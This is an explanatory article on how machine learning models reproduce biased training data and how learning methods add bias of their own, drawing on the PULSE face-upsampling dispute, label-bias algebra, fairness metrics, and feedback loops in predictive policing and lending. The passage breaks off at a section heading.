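# Data Bias and Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning: What a Model Copies and What the Learner Adds

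## What is the difference between data bias and algorithmic bias?

Machine learning fits a model to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Such a model can treat one group of people worse than another for two reasons. Data bias occurs when the examples misrepresent the people the model should serve, so a model that learns the examples well also learns the misrepresentation. Algorithmic bias, in the narrow sense, occurs when the learning method puts a group at a disadvantage beyond anything in the examples, either because the method's assumptions suit that group badly or because it handles uncertainty in a way that favours the majority. Newspapers and many researchers use "algorithmic bias" more loosely, for any unfair output of a computer system, whatever its cause.

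In June 2020 people argued publicly over whether data bias or algorithmic bias was to blame for a picture made by PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program searches the output of StyleGAN, a neural network that invents realistic faces, for a face that matches the blurred input once shrunk to the same size. Many sharp faces shrink to the same small grid of pixels, so the program does not try to restore the original. The search starts at a random point among the faces StyleGAN can make and moves in small steps (a hundred in the paper's experiments) towards a better match.

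On 19 June a programmer put a demonstration online. The next day someone gave it a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. It also turned pixelated pictures of Lucy Liu and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez into pictures of white women, according to Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." StyleGAN had learned from Flickr photographs, mainly of white people. LeCun wrote that if the same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the exchange that followed. LeCun pointed out that the original tweet had not said bias comes only from data, and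 listed five causes of societal bias in such systems: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the model. But LeCun also held that modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs, which leaves data as the primary source of bias. On this view, the most efficient remedy is to show the network each category equally often during training. Alex Rubinsteyn answered that deciding how often to show each category is also an algorithmic choice.

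Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, blamed PULSE's search method. Klingemann used StyleGAN with a different search method and got more varied faces from the same pixelated image of Obama. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), Klingemann said that millions of faces probably reduce to the same pixels, all of them equally correct. If the search was at fault, the generator could make the right sort of face, but PULSE was failing to find it. Clark, in the newsletter *Import AI 202*, advised caution because Klingemann's components were not exactly those of PULSE.

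LeCun and Klingemann were making claims about different stages of one process, and both claims are testable. Testing them takes some vocabulary.

### How a model learns from examples

Most research on fairness concerns supervised learning, which starts from a table of past cases. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) describes a bank that wants help with loan applications. Each row of the bank's table is called an example. It holds features, such as the applicant's income, property and credit history, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, either approve or refuse.

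Training is a search. The designer chooses a family of possible rules, say all weighted sums of the features, and a loss function, which puts a number on each wrong answer. A program then looks for the rule f with the lowest average loss over the N examples:

average error of f = (1/N) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the features of example i and yᵢ for its label. Statisticians call the procedure empirical risk minimisation. The formula has no term for groups. If 5% of the examples come from one group, that group carries 5% of the weight in the average, so a rule can score very well while failing most of the group's members. Ntoutsi (2025), in *The Multifaced Nature of Bias in AI*, makes the general point that traditional algorithms overlook such differences because their objective has no fairness term.

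A low error on the training examples proves little, because a rule could memorise them. Developers therefore set some rows aside before training and measure the error on those. This held-out test exposes memorisation but not faults in the table, since the held-out rows usually come from the same source and have the same faults.

How closely a model can fit its training examples depends on its capacity, which is the complexity of the rules it can represent. A large neural network has far more capacity than a straight line. A model with too much capacity fits chance patterns in the training data (overfitting), and one with too little misses real patterns (underfitting). Regularisation is the usual way to limit capacity. Commonly, the designer adds a penalty to the average error, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that a feature gets a large weight only if this reduces the error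 by more than it increases the penalty.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Part of the trouble in June 2020 was the word "bias", which had a technical meaning in machine learning long before anyone in the field used it for discrimination. In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). This is called inductive bias, and every learner needs it.

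A small example shows why. Suppose the bank describes each applicant by three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of applicant, and the training examples cover six of those kinds with a clear answer for each. Four rules fit all the examples, one for each way of filling in the two missing answers. For either missing kind, two of these rules lead to approval and two to refusal, and no number of further examples of the other six kinds can break the tie. To do better than guessing at random on the missing kinds, the learner must prefer some rules to others on grounds that do not come from the data.

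Ntoutsi lists several such preferences in real learners: a decision tree favours short chains of questions over long ones, the nearest-neighbour method assumes that similar cases have similar answers, and a convolutional network assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. None of these concerns people, but an inductive bias can still be misaligned, meaning that it does not match the true pattern. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) gives a simple example, a straight line fitted to data that follow y = x². The line stays inaccurate however much data one collects.

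Statistical bias is the difference between a learner's average prediction for a particular case and the true value, where the average is taken over many fresh training samples of the same size. Variance is the scatter of those predictions around their average. Statistical bias is related to bias in the sense of a learner's assumptions, but the two are not identical, because a strong assumption that happens to be right need not produce any statistical bias.

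In everyday speech and in law, bias means the unfair treatment of a person or group. Bridewell and colleagues point out that the word's different meanings sometimes confuse the discussion, though they attribute the heat of the arguments to deeper concerns about personhood and dehumanisation. They examine the slogan that algorithms cannot be biased, and cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who compared learning algorithms to the formula y = ax + b, which can hardly be racist. That is fair for a formula that hasn't been fitted to data, but if most people in a population follow a straight line and a minority follow a curve, a straight line fitted to that population will make its errors mostly on the minority. LeCun also set inductive bias aside as "data independent" and not what the tweet was about. But an assumption can be independent of the data without being neutral between groups,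 and algorithmic bias in the narrow sense comes from assumptions of this kind.

### Intended distribution, recorded distribution, outputs

The intended distribution is the population that the model should serve, with correct labels. The recorded distribution is the one that the training and test data come from, including any faults it has. Data bias arises when the recorded distribution differs from the intended one, and algorithmic bias arises when the model's outputs differ from the recorded distribution.

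Suppose that half of the men and half of the women who apply to the bank would repay a loan. Because past loan officers wrongly marked down many women, the bank's files list 50% of the men and 30% of the women as creditworthy. A model trained on the files approves 50% of the men and 20% of the women. Of the final gap of 30 percentage points, 20 came from the data and the learner added 10.

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016), Sorelle Friedler and colleagues similarly distinguished a "construct space" of the qualities a decision-maker cares about from an "observed space" of the measurements that stand in for them. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) summarises the scheme, which ends in a "decision space" of outcomes. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) applies it to students. The observed space contains the grade a student received, and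 the construct space contains the grade the student should have received had there been no discrimination.

Anyone with the data and the model can measure how far the outputs depart from the records, but not how far the records depart from the construct space, which is unobservable by definition. Friedler and colleagues therefore argue that the second comparison requires an assumption. One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are essentially accurate. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so any difference in the records must come from the recording.

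Accurate records of an unequal world are hard to classify. Hellström and colleagues describe "historical bias", which can arise even with perfect sampling and measurement if the world itself leads a model to outcomes that people do not want. Whether this counts as data bias depends on whether the intended distribution is the population as it is or as it would be without the injustice. Statistical methods cannot determine which to use, because the choice depends on what the model is for.

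### What PULSE copied and what it added

The dispute over PULSE can be examined by comparing the racial proportions of the training data with those of the generated faces. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to label a thousand faces from the Flickr collection behind StyleGAN. The annotators labelled 69% of the faces as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither. Black people make up a much larger share of humanity than that, so the collection was already unrepresentative for a tool meant for everyone. When the researchers trained a later version of StyleGAN on the collection and sampled from it without further adjustment, the generated faces kept the same racial proportions, so to this extent LeCun was right that the bias came from the data.

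Menon and colleagues added a section to their paper that examined several possible causes, including the search. They checked whether PULSE failed outright more often for some groups, using 100 photographs from each group in a racially balanced collection. It found a matching face for 79% of the Black subjects, 83% of the white subjects and 90% of the Latino subjects, a spread they judged too small to be the main cause. They also tried many more random starting points, which should have produced more varied faces if Klingemann was right, and reported no effect. They concluded that the most likely source was StyleGAN itself.

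Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, replaced PULSE's search altogether with posterior sampling, which picks a picture at random, with each candidate's chance set by how probable it is given the blurred input. Their comparison on human faces used a different generator for each method, so it cannot isolate the effect of the search, but their experiment with cats and dogs used the same generator for both. They trained that generator on pictures of which 20% were cats, then gave it blurred pictures of 125 cats and 500 dogs, the same proportions. At a resolution of 8 × 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs and 10 of the dogs into cats, which reduced cats from 20% of the input to about 5% of the output. Posterior sampling turned 70 cats into dogs and 59 dogs into cats, which left cats at about 18% of the output.

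A short calculation explains why the way of choosing matters so much. Suppose that 80% of animals are dogs, and that a particular blur is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the animal is a dog is

(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

Dog is still the more likely answer. If no blur favours cats by more than two to one, a method that always picks the more likely answer will produce only dogs, even though one-fifth of the population are cats. Posterior sampling would draw a cat from this blur one time in three. PULSE looks for any face that matches and does not compute such probabilities, so the argument explains the direction of its errors better than their number, which comes from the counts.

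The results from Jalal and colleagues also supported LeCun's Senegal prediction. When they made cats 80% of the training pictures, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats, and only one cat in 500 into a dog. The data determined which group had more of its members misrepresented, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the search. Posterior sampling, run on the same generator, removed most of the excess errors, though the groups' error rates still differed. With the mostly-dog generator, it got 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs wrong. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation: when two groups have equal numbers of errors, the smaller one always has the higher error rate.

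### Prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy

The distinction between faults in the data and faults in the learner is older than PULSE. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) named three causes of unfairness in machine learning.

Negative legacy, an earlier name for data bias, is unfair sampling or labelling in the training data. A bank that refused minority applicants without assessing them will have few records of them, and one that rejected applicants who deserved a loan will have wrong labels. Kamishima and colleagues warn that both faults are hard to detect from the training data alone, and suggest that a small, fairly labelled dataset from elsewhere could help correct the labels.

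Underestimation is a bias that the learner adds. As originally defined, it occurs when a model that would be fair given unlimited examples makes more unfair decisions than its training data contain, because it has not fully converged on a finite set of examples. Kamishima and colleagues illustrated it by predicting whether people had high or low incomes from census records in which about a third of the people were women. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 0.19. A standard classifier, naive Bayes, widened the gap to about 0.34 in its predictions, and deleting gender from the data reduced it only to 0.28. They attributed the widening mainly to Occam's razor, the preference for simple rules, because women with high incomes were a rare pattern and learners tend to drop rare patterns in order to generalise.

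They use "prejudice" to mean a statistical dependence between a sensitive feature, such as race, and something else, not an attitude. In direct prejudice, the model uses the sensitive feature itself. In indirect prejudice, the model doesn't use race, but its predictions still depend on it, for instance because the model uses addresses and people of one race live mostly in one district. The address is then a proxy for race. In latent prejudice, race is statistically related to the other features but not to the outcome. Prejudice doesn't fit neatly into either data bias or algorithmic bias. If people of one race really are concentrated in one district, the records contain no error, and a model that relies on addresses has added nothing to them. Whether it should rely on addresses again depends on the model's purpose.

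Later authors kept the categories of negative legacy and underestimation but dropped prejudice. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, gave underestimation a measurable definition, in which a classifier predicts an infrequent outcome too rarely for a minority group, and linked it to underfitting. Regularisation, the standard remedy for overfitting, can therefore make the bias worse. They still thought that the data were the root of the problem in most cases. Blanzeisky and Cunningham, in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (2021), found that adding artificial examples to the training data can reduce underestimation, but cautioned against concluding that bias is therefore entirely a data problem. A model corrected for underestimation reflects its data accurately, including any negative legacy in them.

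### How to measure a difference between groups

Testing any of these claims requires a measure of bias, and researchers use several. Suppose a model estimates each loan applicant's probability of repayment as either 0.8 or 0.2, and the bank approves everyone who scores 0.8. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. In group A, 60 people score 0.8, of whom 48 would repay, and 40 score 0.2, of whom 8 would repay. In group B, 30 people score 0.8, of whom 24 would repay, and 70 score 0.2, of whom 14 would repay.

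| Measure | What it counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rate | Share of the group that the bank approves | 60% | 30% |
| Error rate | Share of the group with a wrong decision | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | Share refused, among those who would repay | 14% | 37% |
| False positive rate | Share approved, among those who would not repay | 27% | 10% |
| Calibration | Share who would repay, among those scoring 0.8 | 80% | 80% |

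The disparate impact ratio divides the positive rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the other group, which gives 0.5 here. American employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In the census records, the ratio is 11 to 30, or about 0.37, before any model is involved. Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, eight in ten people with a score of 0.8 must repay in each group. This model is perfectly calibrated and has the same error rate for A and B, yet it refuses creditworthy people in group B more than twice as often as in group A. Ntoutsi notes that a model often cannot satisfy several definitions of fairness at once.

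The measures also differ in what they assume. A positive rate can be calculated from the decisions alone, so comparing the rate in the model's outputs with the rate in the records shows what the learner added. Dividing the output rate by the recorded rate for a single group gives an underestimation score. Error rates and calibration depend on who would really have repaid, and normally the only evidence of that is the recorded label. If the bank's files list some of group B's good payers as defaulters, a model that refuses those people is scored as correct.

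## Why does a model trained on biased data reproduce the bias?

Training rewards a model for matching the recorded labels, whether or not they are correct, so a model that minimizes average error will learn to refuse the good payers whom the bank's files list as defaulters. This happens even when training works correctly, and adding more files of the same kind makes the model reproduce the bias more exactly. Both facts follow from a little algebra and an assumption about where the data come from.

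### The IID assumption

Learning theory usually assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (IID). *A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption* (Zheng, Sang and colleagues, 2019) defines this as all data coming independently from a single distribution. "Identically distributed" means that every example, whether a row in the training table or a loan applicant next year, comes from the same distribution of features and labels. "Independent" means that once this distribution is known, one example gives no information about another, so knowing whether one applicant repaid does not help predict whether the next one will.

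IID data can still be biased, because the assumption requires the data to be consistent with one another but not to be correct. Rolls of a loaded die are IID, since every roll has the same lopsided probabilities and no roll affects another. Likewise, a loan officer who marks women down at a steady rate produces IID records.

The assumptions of independence and identical distribution can fail separately. In Zheng and colleagues' examples, independence fails in recommender systems because the data form a time series, while the distribution and the target change during active learning.

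Independence also explains why the log loss is a common loss function. If the rows of a table are independent, the probability a model assigns to the whole column of labels is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each label. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the negative of that sum is the log loss. The model with the lowest log loss is therefore the one that makes the recorded labels most probable.

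### Why the lowest loss belongs to the recorded probabilities

Take all the applicants who share one set of features. Let p be the proportion of them whom the records list as creditworthy, and let q be the probability of creditworthiness that the model outputs for them. The log loss on one applicant is −log q if the label is "creditworthy" and −log(1 − q) if it is not, so a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. The expected loss over these applicants is

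L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Adding and subtracting p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) splits this into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H is the entropy of the recorded labels, which measures how unpredictable they are. It does not depend on q, so no choice of model can change it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output q is from the recorded proportion p. The slope of L with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The loss therefore has a single minimum at q = p, where D is zero.

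Suppose the records list 40% of these applicants as creditworthy. An output of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.67 (using natural logarithms), which is entirely the entropy of the labels. An output of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.42. If every one of these applicants would repay, 0.9 would be much closer to the truth, but it would still have the higher loss because the loss is calculated from the recorded labels.

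The same argument holds for every set of features, so the average loss over the whole population is lowest when the model outputs the recorded proportion for each set. The recorded conditional probability is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor, meaning that no model can do better on this distribution with this loss. If the records are biased, so is this predictor. Squared loss gives the same result, since its expected value, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², is also lowest at q = p.

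A real learner has only a finite sample, so it minimises the average loss over N rows instead of the expected loss. Under the IID assumption, this average approaches the expected loss as N grows. With 100 records of the applicants above, the observed proportion is typically within about 5 percentage points of 0.4, and with 10,000 records, within about half a point. If the true proportion is 1.0, collecting more records does not reduce the remaining error of 0.6. A model with too little capacity may be unable to output both 0.4 for these applicants and the right proportion for everyone else, but more capacity and more data move it towards 0.4.

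### A group with the wrong labels

An example shows how this leads to unfair decisions. Half the people in each of two groups, A and B, are qualified for a loan. The records list 60% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified but are correct about everyone else. The features show each person's group and whether they are actually qualified.

The ideal model for these records gives qualified members of group A a score of 1.0, qualified members of group B a score of 0.4, and everyone else zero. A lender that approves only applicants who score above 0.5 will refuse everyone in group B, including those who are as able to repay as the approved members of group A.

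A held-out test drawn from the same records does not reveal the error. Of every 100 members of group B, 50 are qualified, but the records label 30 of those as unqualified. Adding the 50 who really are unqualified makes 80 "unqualified" labels. A rule that rejects the whole group therefore matches 80 of the 100 labels, while a rule that accepts exactly the qualified people matches only 70 (the 20 qualified people who are labeled correctly and the 50 unqualified).

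| Rule for group B | Agreement with held-out records | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 80% | 50% |
| Accept the qualified | 70% | 100% |

A developer who chose between these rules by test accuracy would pick the one that is right half the time over the one that is always right.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analysed this kind of reversal in a more general model. In their model, even the best rule gets a proportion η of outcomes wrong, and labellers mark each positive member of group B as negative with probability ν. Among the group B members whom the best rule would accept, a proportion 1 − η are truly positive, and (1 − η)(1 − ν) still have a positive label after the mislabelling. If that proportion falls below one half, the rule with the lowest error on the data rejects them all. When outcomes are perfectly predictable, this happens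 once the mislabelling rate exceeds 50%. When the best rule is wrong one time in five, it happens above 37.5%, so less mislabelling is needed to exclude the group when outcomes are harder to predict. The analysis assumes infinitely many samples, so a shortage of data cannot explain the result.

Suppose instead that the model can see neither the group nor a proxy for it, and that the groups are equal in size. Of every 100 qualified people, 50 come from group A, all with correct labels, and 50 from group B, of whom 20 have correct labels. The model cannot tell them apart, so its best output for all of them is 70/100, or 0.7. The faulty labels still make every qualified person's score too low, but they affect both groups equally, and a cut-off of one half approves all of them. If group B made up more than five-sixths of the applicants, however, the shared score would drop below one half and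 the lender would refuse everybody.

Deleting the group column may not be enough to hide the group from a model, because the model can lower its loss by inferring the group from other features. Among qualified people, the expected log loss is 0.61 if the model predicts 0.7 for everyone, and 0.34 if it separates the groups and predicts 1.0 for group A and 0.4 for group B. Any feature that helps to separate the groups reduces the loss by part of that difference. If the only clue is the applicant's district, the model predicts 0.52 for a qualified person from a district where group B makes up 80% of the population, and 0.88 for one from a district where group A makes up 80%. District reduces the loss because it predicts which labels are wrong.

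### Why held-out tests miss the bias

The training and test records in the example satisfy the IID assumption, so the test correctly measures how well the model will predict future records of the same kind. Detecting the bias requires labels from another source, which few datasets have.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 school students that records both a human annotator's guess about how each student would do and the student's actual result. They trained models on the guesses and applied a range of methods that make predictions more equal between groups. Fairer models seemed less accurate when scored against held-out guesses, which is the trade-off that earlier comparisons of such methods had usually found, but they were more accurate when scored against the actual results. Methods that did better on the usual trade-off did worse when scored against the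 actual results.

This is one small dataset, and Defrance and colleagues think some bias probably persists in the actual results too. But the reversal is what we would expect from the arithmetic of the mislabelled group, and other work is consistent with it. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used exam data in which researchers had primed the annotators to mark male students down. When the test labels came from the same annotators, standard methods that did not account for the bias looked better than they were.

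In image segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an object, researchers call this the "biased ruler" effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment on photographs of celebrities in which the experimenters corrupted one subgroup's labels by a known amount and kept the clean ones for comparison. They scored the model by how far its outlines overlapped with the labelled outlines. When they raised the corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap between subgroups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured on the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured on the clean ones. Someone with only the corrupted labels would have reported an improvement. The corrupted labels overstated the gap at 50% corruption and understated it at 75%, so there is no simple correction, such as assuming that the true gap is always larger than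 the measured one.

### Calibration as a by-product of low loss

Matching the records tends to give a model's scores a property that many people regard as fair, which is calibration within groups. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, showed that this tends to happen in ordinary training, with no fairness term in the objective. They started from a dispute over a widely used score for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that its false positive rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the company behind it replied that this followed from the scores being calibrated by race. Both sides treated calibration as something a designer must build in, whereas Liu and colleagues asked how much of it ordinary training produces without that effort.

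They defined a model's calibration gap as the average difference between a person's score and the actual rate of positive outcomes among people with that score in that person's group. Excess loss is the model's expected loss minus the expected loss of the best predictor that knows both the features and the group. The two are related by

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss / κ)

where κ is a constant that depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared loss. As a model approaches the best possible loss, its miscalibration must approach zero. Liu and colleagues also proved that in the worst case no learning algorithm can do substantially better than this.

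A group's average miscalibration is at most 2 × √(excess loss / (s × κ)), where s is the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups. For example, an excess squared loss of 0.0001 guarantees an average miscalibration below 3 percentage points for a group with half the population, but only below 9 points for a group with 5%.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on census records of 48,842 people, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its scores were close to calibrated for gender and race, and only slightly less so when the model was not given this information. As the researchers added training data, the calibration gap shrank along with the model's loss. But the gap between groups' average scores among people with the same actual outcome did not shrink. Liu and colleagues proved that a model with a low enough loss must have this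 second gap whenever the groups' outcome rates differ and the outcomes are not perfectly predictable.

All of these quantities refer to outcomes recorded in the data. In the mislabelling example, the model that gives qualified members of group B a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, because the records list 40% of them as qualified. The model without access to group membership gives qualified members of both groups 0.7. It is badly miscalibrated for both, because the records list 40% of them as qualified in group B and 100% in the other group. By this criterion, the model that gives group B lower scores is the fairer of the two. Finding that a score is calibrated by race is therefore good evidence that the learner has copied its data well, but it doesn't show whether the data are biased. Liu and colleagues similarly noted that calibration is a suitable standard of fairness only where one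 would expect ordinary machine learning to be fair if it had enough data.

### What the IID assumption does, and what happens when the population changes

A model reproduces the bias in its data because training minimizes an average loss over the rows of a table, and that average is lowest when the model's outputs match the table. This happens whether or not the developer assumes the data are IID, since running the same program would produce the same model. The assumption matters for judging the model. If the cases in use come from the same distribution as the table, a low loss on the table means a low loss in use, which is the reason for calling the model a success.

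When the cases in use come from a different distribution, the divergence returns. Suppose that a model has learned the recorded probability p exactly, but that the probability in use is p′. Its expected loss is then

H(p′) + D(p′‖p)

and no quantity of the old data will reduce the second term, since the model already fits the old data perfectly. For qualified members of group B, the correct probability is 1 and the learned one is 0.4. Judged by correct labels, the model loses 0.92 on each of them, where a loss of zero was possible. Label bias is thus one way for the "identically distributed" half to fail. The people may be the same as before, but the labels that the model learned from and the labels that it ought to predict come from different distributions.

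The population can also change. Suppose the bank uses the earlier model, which gave all qualified people a score of 0.7 because their group was not among its inputs, in a town where group B makes up 80% of applicants. Even if loan officers there keep records with the same bias, those records will list only 52% of qualified applicants as qualified. The score of 0.7 was already wrong about who is qualified, and now it is also wrong as a prediction of the records, although only the mix of people has changed. A model that had group as an input would have kept its scores of 1.0 and 0.4, which would still match the records and would still be unfair. A shift in the mix therefore does the most harm where the model has averaged over a difference that its inputs did not show.

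In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write that a model normally needs enough data, suitable inductive biases, and cases from the training distribution to perform well on new cases. When conditions change, they write, it usually performs much worse. One cause is that features unrelated to the right answer can predict the label well in a particular collection. If most photographs of cars in the training data show a highway, a model may learn to recognise the highway, and nothing in ordinary training prevents this. A held-out test set from the same collection will also contain highways, so it may not reveal the problem.

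Theories that relax the assumption usually limit how far the distributions may differ, and their guarantees weaken as the difference grows. Zheng and colleagues argue that the size of the difference alone is a poor guide. Developers often improve image classifiers by adding altered pictures, such as ones with patches erased or two images blended together, even though this moves the training data away from real images. Zheng and colleagues propose separating factors that are relevant to the task, such as the shape of a dog's nose, from irrelevant ones, such as the background, and checking whether the model's answers stay the same when only the irrelevant factors change. For a loan model, someone has to decide whether a difference between groups is relevant to the task, because the records don't show this.

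### When predictions shape later data

Independence between training examples can fail in ordinary ways. A thousand files from one loan officer contain less information about creditworthiness than a thousand files from a thousand officers, because one person's habits affect every file. The learner treats either set as a thousand independent examples, so it will be too confident in what it learns from the single officer's files.

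A feedback loop is more serious. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop as one in which the training or validation data depend on decisions that followed from the model's earlier predictions. This violates the assumption that examples are independent and identically distributed, because later examples depend on earlier ones and their distribution changes as the model does. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which classifies five types of loop, gives the example of speech recognition that works poorly for non-native speakers. If they stop using it, the developers receive recordings only from native speakers, and the next version may be more skewed than the last. The problem is hard to notice because the data no longer include the speakers whose recordings would reveal it.

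Researchers have analysed predictive policing more fully than any other case. These systems use past incidents to forecast where crime will occur, police departments send patrols there, and what the patrols find becomes data for the next forecast. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this process as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. The proportions of the colours represent the system's estimate of where crime happens. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the only officer patrols the area of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

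Suppose that an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to area A and on 11% of visits to area B. If area B holds a share x of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is also for area B is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

For every x between 0 and 1, this is larger than x. At x = 0.5 it is 0.524, and at x = 0.9 it is 0.908. Each new ball tends to raise the share, and a higher share brings more visits. Ensign and colleagues proved that the officer eventually goes to area B almost every time, although dividing the visits in proportion to crime would send only 52% of them there. If the two areas have exactly the same crime rate, the urn settles at a random proportion that depends on how many balls of each colour it held at the start. If it started with one of each, every proportion from all A to all B is equally likely.

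In this model, the officer discovers crime at the true rate and records it without prejudice, so every observation is accurate. The false picture comes from adding up the discoveries without adjusting for the number of visits.

Ensign and colleagues then used estimates of drug use in Oakland, which Lum and Isaac had compiled for a 2016 simulation of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. That earlier simulation had repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, far out of proportion to estimated drug use. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, dividing patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would send 57% to the first, but the urn model sent all of them there. Residents' reports reduce this effect because they come in whether or not an officer is present. If these reports carry the same weight as incidents discovered by police, and residents report at the true rate,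 solving the model's equation for the two areas gives the first 60% of patrols, slightly more than its proportionate share.

A simple repair is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often police patrol the area. If patrols go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10%, the department discards 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those in B. The chance of adding a new incident from an area to the data is then proportional to the real crime rate there, and in simulations the urn moved to the right proportions. The same filter made PredPol's forecasts fluctuate around the correct ratio, without any change to the program. But Ensign and colleagues warn that the filter may not work if discovery or reporting rates do not follow the true crime rate.

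In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older practice that sends officers to the areas with the most recent crime. They ran eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents' reports counted. Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven scenarios and had the smallest average racial gap in police presence in five. But inequality between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight scenarios with PredPol, compared with six when hot-spot maps covered the past month and three when they used a longer history.

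The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards white ones in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes. The drift did not build up steadily, as it does in the urn, because a change in where residents reported crime could temporarily reverse it. Semsar and colleagues assumed that the city's records contained every crime, that residents everywhere reported 40% of crimes, and that patrols had no effect on crime. All three assumptions are doubtful, and the first two remove much of the bias the historical records might contain. The results are therefore better evidence of how the loops behave than of which Baltimore neighbourhoods would suffer.

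A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its model's decisions affect the data used to retrain it. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. Earlier work had shown that if a population reacts only mildly to each new model, repeated retraining settles on a model that is the best one for the population it produces. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) showed that this guarantee no longer holds when the bank retrains on accepted applicants alone. In the paper's counterexample, everyone would repay. Applicants are of two types, and the model has a single weight, zero or more, which raises the score of the rarer type and lowers the score of the other. With complete data, the best weight is zero. But once the weight is even slightly positive, the bank accepts only the rarer type, who make up 10% of applicants. They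 all repay, and retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The bank rejects the other 90%, so it never learns that they would repay too. Because the population in this example does not react to the model, the error comes entirely from the missing repayment data.

Checking for fairness on the same records can hide the problem. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines equality of opportunity, the requirement that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. If the bank counts only the people it approved, that chance is 100% in each group, so the measured gap is always zero. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, the bank refused 14% of the good payers in group A and 37% of those in group B, but both figures would be 0% if calculated from its own repayment records.

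## Which faults in the data carry over into the model, and how strongly?

Any distribution of features x and labels y splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

p(x) describes who is in the data, and p(y | x) describes which labels people with given features receive. A bank distorts p(x) if it keeps few records from one district, and p(y | x) if a loan officer lists good payers as defaulters. The algebra of the log loss shows that a learner copies p(y | x), whereas p(x) only sets how much each kind of person counts in the average loss. A fault in the labels therefore remains however much data the bank collects, while a fault in the sampling may do no lasting harm. Features can also be faulty, if the same entry means different things for different people or reveals less about one group than another.

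### When it matters who is in the sample

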